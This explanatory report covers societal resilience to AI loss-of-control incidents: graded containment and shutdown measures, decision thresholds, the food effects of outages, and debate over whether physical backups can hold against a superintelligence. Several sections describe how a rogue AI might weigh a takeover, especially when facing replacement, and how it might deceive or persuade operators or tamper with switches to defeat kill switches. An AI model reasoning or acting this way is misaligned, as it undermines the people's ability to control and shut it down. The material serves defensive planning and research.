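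Estonia stores copies of its most important records in a data centre in Luxembourg. Under a 2017 agreement, its servers there have legal protection similar to an embassy's, so Luxembourg's authorities can't access them without Estonia's permission. This "data embassy" holds ten databases, including the population, land and pension registers. Estonia designed it so the state could keep working even if it lost every data centre at home to an attack or invasion.

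A fire like the one in Daejeon could not have destroyed both copies of those registers. The comparison is imperfect, because Estonia chose ten essential databases, while G-Drive held everyday documents that Estonia might not have sent abroad either. Distance alone does little to stop an intruder, so an Estonian land register in Luxembourg needs unalterable copies and separate passwords as much as one in Tallinn does. Estonian officials can use the Luxembourg copy only if the international cables still work.

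### How much service is enough, and who can afford it?

Operators cannot restore everything at once, so they need to know what to restore first and how much of it. PCAST's *Cyber-Physical Resilience*, published in February 2024, recommends that the American cybersecurity agency CISA and the agencies responsible for each sector set "minimum viable delivery objectives", which are sector-wide minimum levels for services that people need every day. In a post about the work, also titled *Cyber-Physical Resilience*, Horvitz assumes that failures are inevitable and gives the example of a water treatment plant that maintains a minimum service during a cyberattack, with backup systems and fully manual operation if necessary.

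In *Minimal Viable Delivery Objective*, the industrial-security commentator Peterson (2024) calls this recommendation the report's "gem" and finds much of the rest familiar. He warns against calling everything critical, which would make the list useless for deciding what comes first. PCAST could only advise, and its recommendation leaves the agencies to agree on the numbers.

Defining the minimum service as a number would make planning much easier. Suppose a town of 50,000 people normally uses 150 litres of water per person a day, and its minimum is 15 litres, a common standard in humanitarian emergencies. The water company would have to supply 750 cubic metres a day instead of 7,500. It could then work out which pumps to control by hand and how much fuel they need. Google Cloud suggests asking how much local manual control would sustain the minimum, and how often staff practise it. The town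 would need a higher minimum if it also wanted to fight fires or flush sewers.

Many small utilities can't afford the staff to run everything by hand. Keeping one person at a pumping station day and night takes about five employees, including cover for weekends and holidays, so ten stations would take about 50. If one station could deliver the minimum supply, the utility would need only five people to run it, and could fit the others with relief valves and hand switches to protect them until the software was restored.

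The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, is trying to help operators like this one through its Fragile Foundations Sprint. *IST Launches the Fragile Foundations Sprint to Confront AI Cyber Disruption* (2026) describes them as "cyber-poor", meaning they lack incentives, information or resources. The sprint began in August 2026 and brings together volunteers to do preliminary work for practical guidance on AI-powered attacks. It is due to end on 10 December 2026, so operators can't yet test its advice. Guidance would help with the lack of information, but a small water company would still need money for the valves and the five people.

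## Could society withstand shutting down AI systems or networks on purpose?

A government may one day have to cause an outage itself, by closing data centres, cutting networks or switching off power to stop an AI that nobody can control. Operators would restore services much as they do after an attack, but someone would first have to decide that the AI was more dangerous than the outage. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a framework for matching the size of a shutdown to the threat. It extends earlier work on emergency planning, including *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). The paper relies on reasoning and analogy, and reports no tests.

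He follows Bengio and colleagues in defining loss of control as a situation where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A response plan helps only if control can be regained, so he wants society to act in advance to prevent situations where it can't.

### Accidents and adversaries

Suppose thousands of AI purchasing agents from different companies bid against one another for electricity, faster than anyone can step in. No agent is trying to escape control, and the problem stops when somebody disconnects them. Gruetzemacher calls this accidental loss of control. In adversarial loss of control, an AI intentionally undermines human control and works against people's efforts to respond.

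He recommends circuit breakers for accidents and escalating measures for adversaries. Circuit breakers are automatic mechanisms, set up in advance and designed for a quick reset. Officials authorise each escalating measure, with more senior officials approving more drastic ones, and keep it in force until they have verified that the threat is gone.

He also counts it as an accident when a society depends on AI for so long that people lose the skills to manage without it. A circuit breaker seems a poor remedy for that, because if nurses can no longer triage patients without the software, switching it off causes the harm that planners fear.

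Containment targets the data centres, networks, robots, factories and power that an AI needs to operate. Gruetzemacher lists them in roughly that order because shutting down the later ones would do more damage to society. He then sorts containment measures into three classes.

| Class | What authorities restrict | Against an accident | Against an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single facility | Automatic off switches; isolated test environments; steps that need human approval | Closer monitoring; isolating particular systems; AI tools that work against the rogue AI |
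| 1 | Data centres, networks or robots over a wider area | Emergency orders from regulators; splitting up national networks; limits on computing | Cutting networks; denying the AI computing power; a coordinated international response |
| 2 | Power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic side effects |

Class 2 measures would probably disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would reserve them for cases where humanity is about to lose control of its future.

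Containing an AI doesn't remove it, and restoring services too early would bring back the original danger. The shutdown may therefore have to continue long after the AI has stopped doing damage, and the harm from lost services grows every day.

The framework also depends on knowing which kind of incident is under way. Chaos in an electricity market might look the same whether an accident or an adversary caused it, and officials who mistook an adversary for an accident could reset the system within the hour. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework and lists this as a limitation. Identifying the attacker was also a central concern for participants in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a crisis exercise about a cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

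### What existing circuit breakers can rely on

Gruetzemacher argues that countries could introduce AI circuit breakers now with little political difficulty, because stock markets, nuclear reactors and power grids already have similar mechanisms.

American stock markets halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% below its previous close. They halt again at 13%, and at 20% they close for the day. The 7% rule stopped trading on four days in March 2020. Each halt gave investors time to think before trading resumed.

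In a nuclear reactor, sensors trigger an emergency shutdown called a SCRAM, which pushes control rods into the core and stops the chain reaction within seconds. The fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6% of full power, so the plant still needs cooling. The three reactors running at Fukushima in 2011 shut down as designed, but melted down after the tsunami disabled their cooling.

Power grids use load shedding, which deliberately cuts power to some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. American grids normally run at 60 Hz, and load shedding usually starts when the frequency falls to about 59.5 Hz or slightly lower. It couldn't prevent the Iberian blackout, because the problem there was rising voltage.

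These mechanisms all respond to a price, neutron count or frequency that operators can measure, but loss of control has no equivalent measure. Unusual computing use or network traffic might serve as a warning, but a popular new product could cause both. Stock markets can also reopen after 15 minutes even if nobody knows why prices fell, while reopening a data centre before finding the cause may restart the incident.

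People can also change their behaviour because a breaker exists. In January 2016, Chinese regulators introduced trading halts for market falls of 5% and 7%. Traders seem to have hurried to sell before trading stopped, which pushed prices down faster. The market closed early twice in four days, and the regulators suspended the rule. Companies that expected an AI shutdown might rush to finish urgent work, and the extra activity could trigger the shutdown.

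Reactor designers reduce false alarms by requiring several sensors to agree. Suppose each of four independent sensors has a 1% chance of giving a false alarm, and the reactor shuts down only if at least two raise an alarm. The chance of a false shutdown is then about 0.06%. If each sensor also has a 1% chance of missing a real emergency, the chance that fewer than two detect it is only 0.0004%. Combining AI detectors might help much less, because different models often make the same mistakes.

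Gruetzemacher wants a faulty AI circuit breaker to leave the system disconnected. That is safer if the AI is dangerous, but every fault in the breaker would then cause an outage, so a hospital would need its manual fallback more often.

### How sure must a government be?

A decision to shut down can be written as a comparison of expected harms. Let:

- p = the probability that the threat is real;
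- D = the harm the AI would do if nobody stopped it;
- C = the harm the shutdown would cause;
- r = the chance that the shutdown would stop a real threat.

Without a shutdown, the expected harm is pD. With one, it is C + p(1 − r)D, because the shutdown always does its own damage and sometimes fails. The shutdown is the better choice when C + p(1 − r)D < pD, which simplifies to:

p > C / (rD)

If D is 100, C is 20 and r is 0.5, the threshold is 20 / (0.5 × 100) = 40%. The next table shows how the threshold changes, with D still at 100.

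| Case | C | r | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 | 0.5 | 40% |
| Shutdown does half as much harm | 10 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Shutdown works more often | 20 | 0.8 | 25% |
| Essential services stay connected, which halves both C and r | 10 | 0.25 | 40% |
| Shutdown rarely works | 20 | 0.15 | Over 100%, so never |

Gruetzemacher's two kinds of resilience correspond to r and C. Resilience to "impossible" scenarios keeps containment possible, so it raises r. One of his examples is giving large power stations a physical off switch that people control and no software can override. Resilience to containment measures makes their side effects survivable, so it lowers C. For this, he prioritizes food, medical supplies and electricity, and he expects leaders to act more readily if they know the country can cope.

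He suggests using a class of containment once the incident's damage reaches roughly the damage the containment would do. In the notation above, this means acting when D exceeds C, which is correct only if the threat is certain and the shutdown is sure to work. In the starting case, even a certain threat would justify a shutdown only if it would do at least twice as much harm as the shutdown.

Making a shutdown less harmful also makes mistaken shutdowns more likely. Suppose a government receives 100 alarms over many years, and their probabilities of being real are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so about half of them are real.

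| | C = 20 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 40% | 20% |
| Shutdowns | 60 | 80 |
| Mistaken shutdowns | 18 | 32 |
| Real threats that meet no shutdown | 8 | 2 |
| Total harm from mistaken shutdowns | 360 | 320 |

With the lower threshold, the government makes 14 more mistakes, but its mistakes do slightly less harm in total, and it leaves six fewer real threats unanswered. However, the assumption that alarms are evenly spread favors the lower threshold. If most alarms were weak, with many between 20% and 40%, the lower threshold would add far more mistakes.

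Automatic shutdowns are particularly prone to error because real threats are probably rare. Suppose that a detector checks for trouble once a day and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of days, or about once every three years, and that a real threat has a 1% chance of arising in any year and the detector catches 90% of them. Only about 2.4% of its alarms would be real, far below the 40% needed to justify cutting a national network. But isolating one data centre might do only 0.5 units of harm, and if it also had a 50% chance of averting the full 100 units, the threshold would be 1%. The detector could therefore reasonably control a Class 0 breaker but would be unsuitable for a Class 1 or 2 breaker.

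The formula is least helpful when D is very large. Valuing humanity's survival at 10,000 units instead of 100 lowers the threshold from 40% to 0.4%, and the detector's false alarms would then justify a national shutdown every three years. Gruetzemacher avoids this by requiring extremely high confidence before any Class 2 measure, although he accepts that officials may be unable to get it quickly. His caution makes sense if cutting off power could itself cause a catastrophe, since C would then be very large too. Repeated false alarms might also lead operators to ignore the next order, which would reduce r.

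Escalation can help because the less disruptive steps may provide evidence. If isolating a data centre stops the suspicious activity, officials may never need to consider shutting down the power grid. If it doesn't, they have lost time, and both r and the harm they can still avert may have fallen.

### A pulse, an internet shutdown and AI against AI

The most drastic proposals would need a high r to justify their harm. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, examines three that the United States might in theory carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. Vermeer told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". The paper considers an AI that has spread around the world, or is about to, and poses an imminent threat of catastrophe, and it leaves out local measures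 such as cutting power to a data centre.

A nuclear explosion in space produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics and power lines on the ground. Vermeer doubts that this would reliably disable an AI's computers, because ordinary building materials weaken the pulse and large data centres may block even more of it. There is no practical way to find out without setting one off. He estimates that strongly affecting a tenth of the world's land could take about 150 explosions. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. The pulses could also do more harm to people's ability to respond than to the AI, since the response depends on power and communications.

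Shutting down the internet would be hard because its designers built it to survive the loss of many parts. Control is spread among companies and authorities in many countries, and Vermeer questions whether the United States could get all the necessary ones to act at once. Physically disconnecting it would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, near-unanimous international agreement, and equipment that doesn't exist yet. Even then, he expects traffic to slow rather than stop. Meanwhile, people would lose payments, public safety systems and some industrial controls, and would have to remove the AI without using the internet to coordinate.

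Vermeer also considers two kinds of AI tool. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the capacity that the rogue AI needs, while a "hunter/killer AI" would find and delete it. Neither exists, and nobody knows whether they could compete with a highly capable rogue AI. A hunter might need as much freedom as its target, and people could then lose control of the hunter as well. Its owners could give it whole data centres to run on, which might be an important advantage. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than a pulse or an internet shutdown, but calls them highly speculative. Gruetzemacher sees them as more useful for removing an AI after containment, since they can't immediately cut off its power or computing.

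Vermeer concludes that existing tools may offer no effective answer to an AI that has spread worldwide, so prevention is essential. He expects advance planning to open up better options, such as local and national shutdowns coordinated between countries. He gives no probabilities, but his doubts suggest a low r for a pulse or a global internet shutdown, and both have a very high C. Once r falls below C/D, no amount of evidence about the AI can justify the measure. This reasoning doesn't rule out smaller shutdowns. Gruetzemacher peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper and builds on it, so their analyses are not fully independent.

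### What would people eat?

Food production gives some idea of how large C could become. In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023) estimated how much farmers could grow if an event such as a solar storm, electromagnetic pulse or cyberattack cut off electricity worldwide and stopped industry.

They first compared farmland around the world to estimate how yields depend on fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate and soil. They then removed the inputs that farmers would lose. In the first year, farmers have enough diesel for their machines but only about a tenth of the usual fertiliser and pesticides, and no irrigation that depends on powered pumps. From the second year, the diesel, fertiliser and pesticides are gone, and cattle pull the ploughs.

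| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, after stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Parts of Europe, the Americas, India, China and Indonesia could lose up to 75%, while Africa, where many farmers use fewer industrial inputs, loses about 26% on average over both phases. Losses could be worse because the researchers had no suitable data on modern seed varieties and assumed that enough transport would keep working to supply farms and distribute food.

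Such losses have no modern precedent. Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues (2026), in *The Largest Crop Production Shocks*, found that global crop production rarely fell by more than 5% between 1961 and 2023, and note that food stocks rarely last longer than a year.

Trade would spread the shortage to countries that import food. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) combined the second-phase yields with 2022 trade data for the same four crops. It found that most countries would lose 25 to 50% of their food imports. For wheat, the loss would mostly be 20 to 30%, but 40 to 60% in some African and European countries.

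They assumed that each country's exports would fall by the same percentage as its yields, and left out price changes and other wider economic effects. This is probably optimistic. Suppose a country harvests 100 tonnes of wheat, eats 70 and exports 30, and its harvest then falls by 40% to 60 tonnes. In the model it exports 18 tonnes and keeps 42. A real government might keep all 60, since even that is less than its people normally eat, and its customers would get nothing.

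Florian Ulrich Jehn and David Denkenberger worked on both studies, and the trade study uses the other's yields, so it can't confirm them. Denkenberger and several of his co-authors on the yield study belong to ALLFED, an organisation that works on feeding people after global catastrophes. *It's time to consider global catastrophic food failures* (Wescombe, García Martínez and colleagues, 2025), a separate call for preparation, lists AI among the possible causes of a massive food shock.

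Neither study modelled a deliberate shutdown, and how well their results apply depends on what authorities shut down and for how long. An electromagnetic pulse would come closest to the scenarios they modelled. It could destroy large transformers, which Moersdorf and colleagues say take 12 to 24 months to make. If authorities only switch off power stations, the equipment survives, and a one-week shutdown might barely affect the harvest unless it interrupted planting or irrigation. But people could still go hungry within days if shops couldn't take payments, warehouses couldn't keep food cold and lorries couldn't refuel. The studies largely leave out these distribution problems. A whole continent without power would also need a black start with no help from neighbours, which Portugal found very difficult in 2025.

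A country preparing for a short shutdown would therefore need food near where people live, cash or another offline way to pay for it, and fuel for deliveries. For a shutdown lasting a year or more, it would also need fertiliser, seeds, and tools that work without diesel. Gruetzemacher thinks building this resilience is politically easier than slowing AI development. He may be right, because the same resilience would help after a solar storm or a cyberattack, but he gives no costs and says it is unknown how robust governments' existing plans are.

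### Would preparation deter an AI?

Gruetzemacher claims that preparation might also deter an AI from attempting a takeover. If a society can survive drastic containment, its threat to use containment is more believable, and an AI considering a takeover would be less certain of the outcome. This benefit could apply only to an adversarial AI, since an accident can't be deterred.

Suppose an AI values its present position at 30 and complete control at 100, and would lose everything if it tried to take control and failed. Trying makes sense only if the chance of success exceeds 30%, so preparation that reduced the chance from 40% to 20% would deter it. But if the AI expects its developers to replace it next week, its present position may be worth only 5, and a 20% chance would be enough to justify an attempt. Gruetzemacher writes that systems that know they will be replaced may take significant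 risks.

Deterrence also requires the AI to know about the preparations, believe in them and weigh its chances in roughly this way. Even then, it may only wait for better odds. A more believable threat of shutdown could also encourage it to act first. Nuclear strategy involves the same danger, because a country that expects an attack may strike before it comes.

Gruetzemacher supports the claim about deterrence with theory but no experiments, and Vermeer left deterrence out of his analysis. A government deciding whether to pay for food stores and manual controls should probably assign no value to deterrence. The stores would still reduce the harm of a shutdown, including a mistaken one.

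## Could any backup hold against an AI more capable than its designers?

Food stores and hand-operated switches would make a shutdown less harmful, but an AI might also try to sabotage them. Engineers usually judge a backup by listing what could go wrong with it. That list may be badly incomplete if the attacker is a superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses people at nearly every task. Nobody has tested a backup against one, so optimists and pessimists both argue from theory and from experience with weaker attackers.

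### Limits on any intelligence

Optimists begin with tasks that stay impossible, or extremely slow, however clever the attacker is. In *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), Edward Geist and Alvin Moon of RAND proposed a framework for identifying such limits. Vermeer and Heitzenrater (2025) build on earlier RAND work of this kind in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, basing security on limits to computation, information and the manipulation of physical objects. They call this a hypothesis that still needs testing, and accept that perfect containment may never exist.

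Limits on computation protect encrypted files. An attacker who has to guess a 256-bit key must try, on average, half of the 2²⁵⁶ possibilities. A billion machines, each testing a billion billion keys a second, would take about 2 × 10⁴² years. A quantum computer would need only about 2¹²⁸ steps, but at a billion billion steps a second it would still take trillions of years.

This protection assumes that the attacker has to guess the key. But nobody has proved that common ciphers have no shortcut, and an attacker might also copy the key. Walsh's *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) cites computational limits as a reason to doubt runaway progress in AI, but concedes that many of these limits describe only the worst cases. AI often finds good answers to problems that no computer could solve perfectly.

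Limits on information can be stronger. In a one-time pad, the sender and receiver share a random key as long as the message and use it only once. The sender numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25 and adds each letter of the key to the matching letter of the message, returning to A after Z. The message OPEN with the key XQJR becomes LFNE. SHUT with the key TYTL also becomes LFNE. Every four-letter message has some key that produces LFNE, so an eavesdropper learns only the length, however intelligent it is. The pad doesn't keep the message secret if the eavesdropper reads the key or the screen at either end, and it doesn't stop anyone from altering the message on the way.

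Vermeer and Heitzenrater use the pad in a scenario where an AI called AIvan tries to intercept a message between two people, Alice and Bob. They give AIvan progressively greater powers, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics. The defenders respond by taking keys offline, shielding equipment against radio signals, adopting ciphers designed to resist quantum computers and finally using the pad. With each layer, AIvan needs more time, computing or energy and is more likely to be detected. Vermeer and Heitzenrater hope such safeguards could "deny, delay, and expose" an attack even if they couldn't rule it out.

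### A power station with a physical switch

Suppose an AI controls every computer and phone line at a gas-fired power station but can't move objects there. An electromagnet holds the fuel valve open. When somebody turns a hand switch, the magnet loses its current, a spring closes the valve, and the turbine stops. To restart it, two operators must turn separate keys at the same moment, in locks too far apart for one person to reach both. The keys complete an electrical circuit with no software in it.

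In Vermeer and Heitzenrater's terms, which come from security engineering, the open circuit is a "primitive", a building block that relies on physics. The two-key rule is a "protocol", which combines such blocks. "Practices" keep the protocol usable, such as having two trained operators on every shift. The "threat model" is the set of assumptions about what the attacker can do, which here is control computers but not objects. A robot on the site would break that assumption, so the design would guarantee much less.

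| What the AI attempts | Does the design prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Keep the turbine running after somebody turns the switch | Yes |
| Restart the turbine remotely | Yes |
| Restart it by deceiving or bribing one operator | Yes, if the other refuses |
| Restart it by persuading both operators | No, but this is harder |
| Persuade staff not to turn the switch | No |
| Damage equipment before anybody turns the switch | No; this needs other physical limits, such as relief valves |
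| Cut off customers by stopping the turbine | No; the AI can use the normal controls or a false alarm |
| Attack a different power station | No |

Persuasion therefore remains a serious gap. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that an AI can't rely on persuasion to work, and that each attempt risks exposing the AI. How much protection this gives depends heavily on timing. If each of two operators has a 5% chance of giving in to a deception and they decide independently, both give in 0.25% of the time. If a fifth of each operator's failures come from something that deceives both at once, such as a forged order from head office, the earlier formula for common-cause failures puts the chance that both give in at about 1.2%. The example also assumes that staff report 10% of failed attempts, and that one report is enough to stop any later attempt at every station.

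| Chance that the AI restarts at least one station | Operators decide independently | Some deceptions work on both |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.25% | 1.2% |
| One attempt after another until somebody reports it | 2.4% | 11% |
| 100 stations at the same moment | 22% | 69% |

These figures are invented, but they show why an AI that can talk to everyone at once is more dangerous than an equally persuasive human fraudster. A mandatory wait of a few hours before any restart would give a warning time to reach the other stations, but it would also slow every genuine recovery from a blackout.

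Designers can protect a restart code in a similar way by splitting it. Suppose the code is 42. The designer draws the line y = 42 + 5x, gives one operator the point (1, 47) and the other the point (2, 52), and destroys the drawing. Together they can redraw the line and find 42 where it crosses the vertical axis. One point alone fits a line through any code. (Real schemes use slightly different arithmetic to make this exact.) One deceived operator can't give the code away, but a forged order that convinces both still works.

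### Why pessimists expect the AI to win

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that people could not manage a conflict with a superintelligence. They expect humanity to lose without claiming to know how, just as a chess player can be sure of losing to a much stronger program without predicting its moves. They compare the problem to building space probes, which nobody can repair after launch; nuclear reactors, which can run out of control faster than people can react; and secure computers, whose attackers search for the one case the designers overlooked. They also think humanity would get no second attempt.

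An episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) describes a related argument about a chimpanzee that climbs a tree and feels safe from people because it can't imagine ladders or helicopters. No list of blocked routes can answer this argument, because the dangerous route is one that nobody thought to list. But the argument applies to every safeguard, including any that would work, so it can't help an engineer choose between them. A proof can also sometimes close a route without anyone imagining the attack, as one-time pad encryption shows.

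In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argue that strict containment is impossible in principle. They consider a checker that can always tell whether running a program would harm people. If a program runs some other calculation first and does harm only once that calculation ends, the checker has to know whether the calculation ever ends. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every calculation. The proof rules out a perfect checker for all possible programs, but it doesn't rule out a hand switch that stops the turbine regardless of what the software was about to do.

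The more practical objections come from *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an Effective Altruism Forum commentary on Vermeer and Heitzenrater's paper. It quotes their claim that many existing safeguards "might be sufficient to also keep out an arbitrarily intelligent AI agent", and replies that people have already defeated several of these safeguards. Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, reached computers that had no internet connection. Encryption and shielded rooms fail if the AI can manipulate someone with access. A slow connection may not help either. At a million bits a second, stealing a one-terabyte AI model would take about 93 days, but sending a forged 1,000-character order would take eight milliseconds.

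The essay also describes Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiments, in which he played a confined superintelligence and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. He often succeeded, although some gatekeepers held out. The participants kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can check what persuaded the gatekeepers who gave in. The experiments suggest that one person is a weak safeguard, but they didn't test a setup in which two people had to agree to the release. The essay rates Vermeer and Heitzenrater's ideas on persuasion above the rest of their case. The only point it questions in those ideas is the claim that several guards would make the AI's chance of success "vanishingly small".

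Even the hand switch depends on computers before it is installed. An engineer designs it on a computer, factory machines make it from digital files, and software assigns each unit to a customer. An AI with access to these systems might alter the switch before it reaches the customer. Simple parts are easier to defend, since an electrician can open a switch and test its few pieces, while nobody can inspect every one of the billions of transistors in a modern chip. A company relying on such switches would have to check each one by hand and keep tested spares.

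### Can intelligence replace resources?

Much of the dispute is about what an AI could achieve by thinking alone. On some problems, extra intelligence eventually stops helping. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) quotes the example of checkers, which computers have solved completely, so no player can improve on their play. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains that prediction also has limits, because tiny uncertainties in a chaotic system grow until they make its motion unpredictable. If an error doubles every second, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten seconds.

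However, an AI doesn't need to reach these limits to defeat people. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, under *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, imagines an AI equivalent to 10 trillion unusually smart people working together at 100 times human speed, with trillions of robot bodies. It could not predict everything, but it would greatly outmatch humanity. The example only partly supports the pessimists, because this AI already has enormous resources, and the dispute is about whether an AI could get them from inside a data centre.

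In chess, greater skill can make up for some missing material, but not any amount. The best programs can start without a queen and still beat most amateurs, but with that handicap they lose to a grandmaster who has plenty of time. The real world has far more possible moves, which probably favours the cleverer side. Researchers could learn more by letting AI agents of increasing ability attack the same defended system, with the same time and computing power. If the success rate levelled off well below 100%, that would support the view that a backup could hold, though a still more capable AI might find a new route.

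### How much time would defenders have?

The hardening essay objects that Vermeer and Heitzenrater rely on slow AI progress, because they want engineers to evaluate security "repeatedly and thoroughly". This could take years, and replacing equipment takes longer. If control equipment lasts 20 years, companies replace about 5% of it annually and could harden 15% in three years. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world can prepare. At the same rate, companies could replace about two thirds of the equipment by then.

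Nobody can settle whether a backup would hold by observing today's AI, since the most worrying scenario is a sudden acceleration once AI systems do most AI research. Defenders may not know when their time is running out. Somani and colleagues found no clear consensus on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* concludes that societies must develop the tools for a crisis long before it arrives, but leaves open what safeguards, "if any", could constrain a superintelligence.

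### Would AI help defenders or attackers more?

A slower timetable would help less if each new model helped attackers more than defenders. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told US senators that an AI equal to a million top programmers could disrupt the current balance between cyber attack and defence. Such an AI could search for weaknesses to exploit or to repair.

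Suppose a program has 100 flaws and an AI can find 90 of them. If the defender uses the AI first and repairs all 90, an attacker with the same AI will find few new ones. An attacker with a better AI that also finds nine of the remaining ten can exploit those nine. Defenders can benefit greatly from AI as long as theirs is roughly as good as the attacker's, but a superintelligence that escaped from the leading developer would, by assumption, be better than theirs. Defenders might have only weaker models, or copies of the AI they were fighting.

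Defenders might escape the race to fix flaws before attackers exploit them by proving mathematically that software follows its specification. Researchers published such a proof in 2009 for seL4, the core of an operating system. It took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and it assumes that the hardware works correctly. If AI greatly reduced this labor, defenders could block many kinds of attack without having to outthink the attacker. To see which side is gaining, researchers could measure, for each new generation of AI, how long repairs take to reach working systems and how long attackers need to exploit the same flaws.

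### How much of the world would need hardening?

Vermeer and Heitzenrater want to protect critical infrastructure. The hardening essay describes a much larger task, because it considers an AI that kills 1% of the world's population and frightens the rest into submission. To prevent this, governments would have to secure nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, food and water supplies, nuclear power plants and self-driving cars. Defences built for existing technology might also be useless against weapons based on new science.

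Suppose a country hardens 10,000 sites so well that each has a 99.9% chance of withstanding an attack. On average ten fail, and the chance that none fails is less than one in 20,000. If the sites are water pumping stations, the country still has nearly all its water, but if they are laboratories holding dangerous viruses, one failure could cause a catastrophe. Backups only have to keep enough sites working, so a superhuman attacker doesn't automatically make them useless. The same reasoning helps explain why Vermeer can hope to protect particular systems while doubting that existing tools would reliably stop an AI that had already spread around the world.

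A government could narrow the disagreement by listing which sites must never fail and which can fail in small numbers, then counting both. It could remove some of the most dangerous sites from the list, for example by destroying virus stocks that nobody needs. The essay calls for similar measures, including giving fewer people access to such weapons and to the controls of vital infrastructure. It also points out that successful hardening, unlike work on the AI model, would protect people against any superintelligence, including one that faithfully obeyed a terrorist.

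## How are technical backups tested in simulated environments?

A government that has listed the sites that must never fail still needs evidence that each site's backup works. Engineers can get this evidence by running a calculation on a laptop, cutting the power to a real building, or using one of several methods in between. More realistic tests usually cost more and do more damage if they go wrong.

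| Method | Real | Simulated | Measured | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer model of a network | The map of connections | Everything else | How far a failure spreads | Anything the modeller left out |
| Digital twin | Readings from the working system | The system's response to a fault | Pressure, voltage or load after an imagined failure | Parts that no sensor watches; false readings |
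| Real controllers on simulated plant | Control equipment and its software | Pumps, pipes, turbines | Whether the controller responds correctly and in time | Worn machinery; staff errors |
| Cyber range | Operating systems and security software | The organisation, its users and usually its machinery | How far an attack gets, and how fast | Forgotten equipment; the habits of real users |
| Fault injection in a running service | The service and its customers | Only the cause of the fault | Service that customers lose | Faults that nobody thought to inject |
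| Live exercise | Staff and some equipment | The attack, and usually the scale | Whether people can restore service, and how long they take | Problems that appear only at full size |

The order is approximate. For a company that already runs an online service, injecting faults into that service may cost less than building a range.

### From a calculation to real equipment

Suppose the water company from the earlier example wants to know whether it can deliver 750 cubic metres a day without its software. A computer model of the pipes can show which pumps would be enough. A digital twin adds current readings from those pipes, so engineers can close a valve on the screen and see how today's pressures would change. But if the real valve has rusted open, neither method will reveal it, because no reading changes until somebody tries to close it. The twin will also be wrong if an intruder falsifies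 the readings.

The company could then use hardware-in-the-loop testing, which connects its real pump controller to a computer that calculates the pressure in a simulated pipe. Engineers can raise the simulated pressure and see whether the controller slows the pump at 8 bar, without risking a real pipe. They still won't find a real relief valve with an overtightened spring, because the valve in the test is also simulated.

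A cyber range can include the office network that an intruder might enter through. *ICSrange* (2019) describes one for industrial control systems. The range recreates a company's servers, its control system and the messages between controllers with commercial and open-source products, while a computer simulates the industrial process. Staff can use it to practise attacks and plan their response, but they would need a different test to learn how a real turbine behaves when it stops suddenly.

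### Netflix switches off its own servers

Netflix has published accounts of its fault-injection programme since 2011. A tool called Chaos Monkey switches off randomly chosen servers in the live service during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. In a larger exercise, Chaos Kong, engineers move customers away from an entire region of Amazon's data centres. They judge the result mainly by how many videos customers start per second.

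In September 2015, an Amazon database service failed in one of these regions. Netflix reported only a brief drop in availability and credited its Chaos Kong exercises. This is the company's own account, and nobody knows how Netflix would have coped without the practice. Netflix's later experiments allow a better comparison because they inject a fault for a small group of customers and leave an equal group alone. They stop automatically if too many people in the first group can't watch.

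The benefits office could copy this by making its AI unavailable for a random 1% of claims and checking whether staff decide them in time. A hospital has to be more careful, because a patient can't simply try again the way a viewer can when a film won't start. It could begin with the spare server, then switch off the main one on a quiet morning with extra nurses present.

Random faults are also a poor imitation of an attacker, who would pick the server whose loss does most damage.

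### A blackout on Plum Island

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested power grid recovery while people tried to prevent it. Its RADICS programme developed tools to detect a cyberattack on the grid and restore power, aiming to do so within seven days, according to Daily Energy Insider. DARPA ran several of the trials on Plum Island, a federal research site off Long Island, where it could separate part of the island from the main grid.

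The exercise in November 2018 lasted a week. ExecutiveGov reports that at least 100 people took part, in teams of grid operators, cybersecurity researchers and attackers. In the scenario, the power had been out for weeks. Two mock utilities had to restart from a generator, one substation at a time, and synchronise their grids while the attacks continued (CyberScoop). At one point the operators could get power to an important site only from the one utility still running, and the researchers had to keep that utility free of malware (Defense One, 2018).

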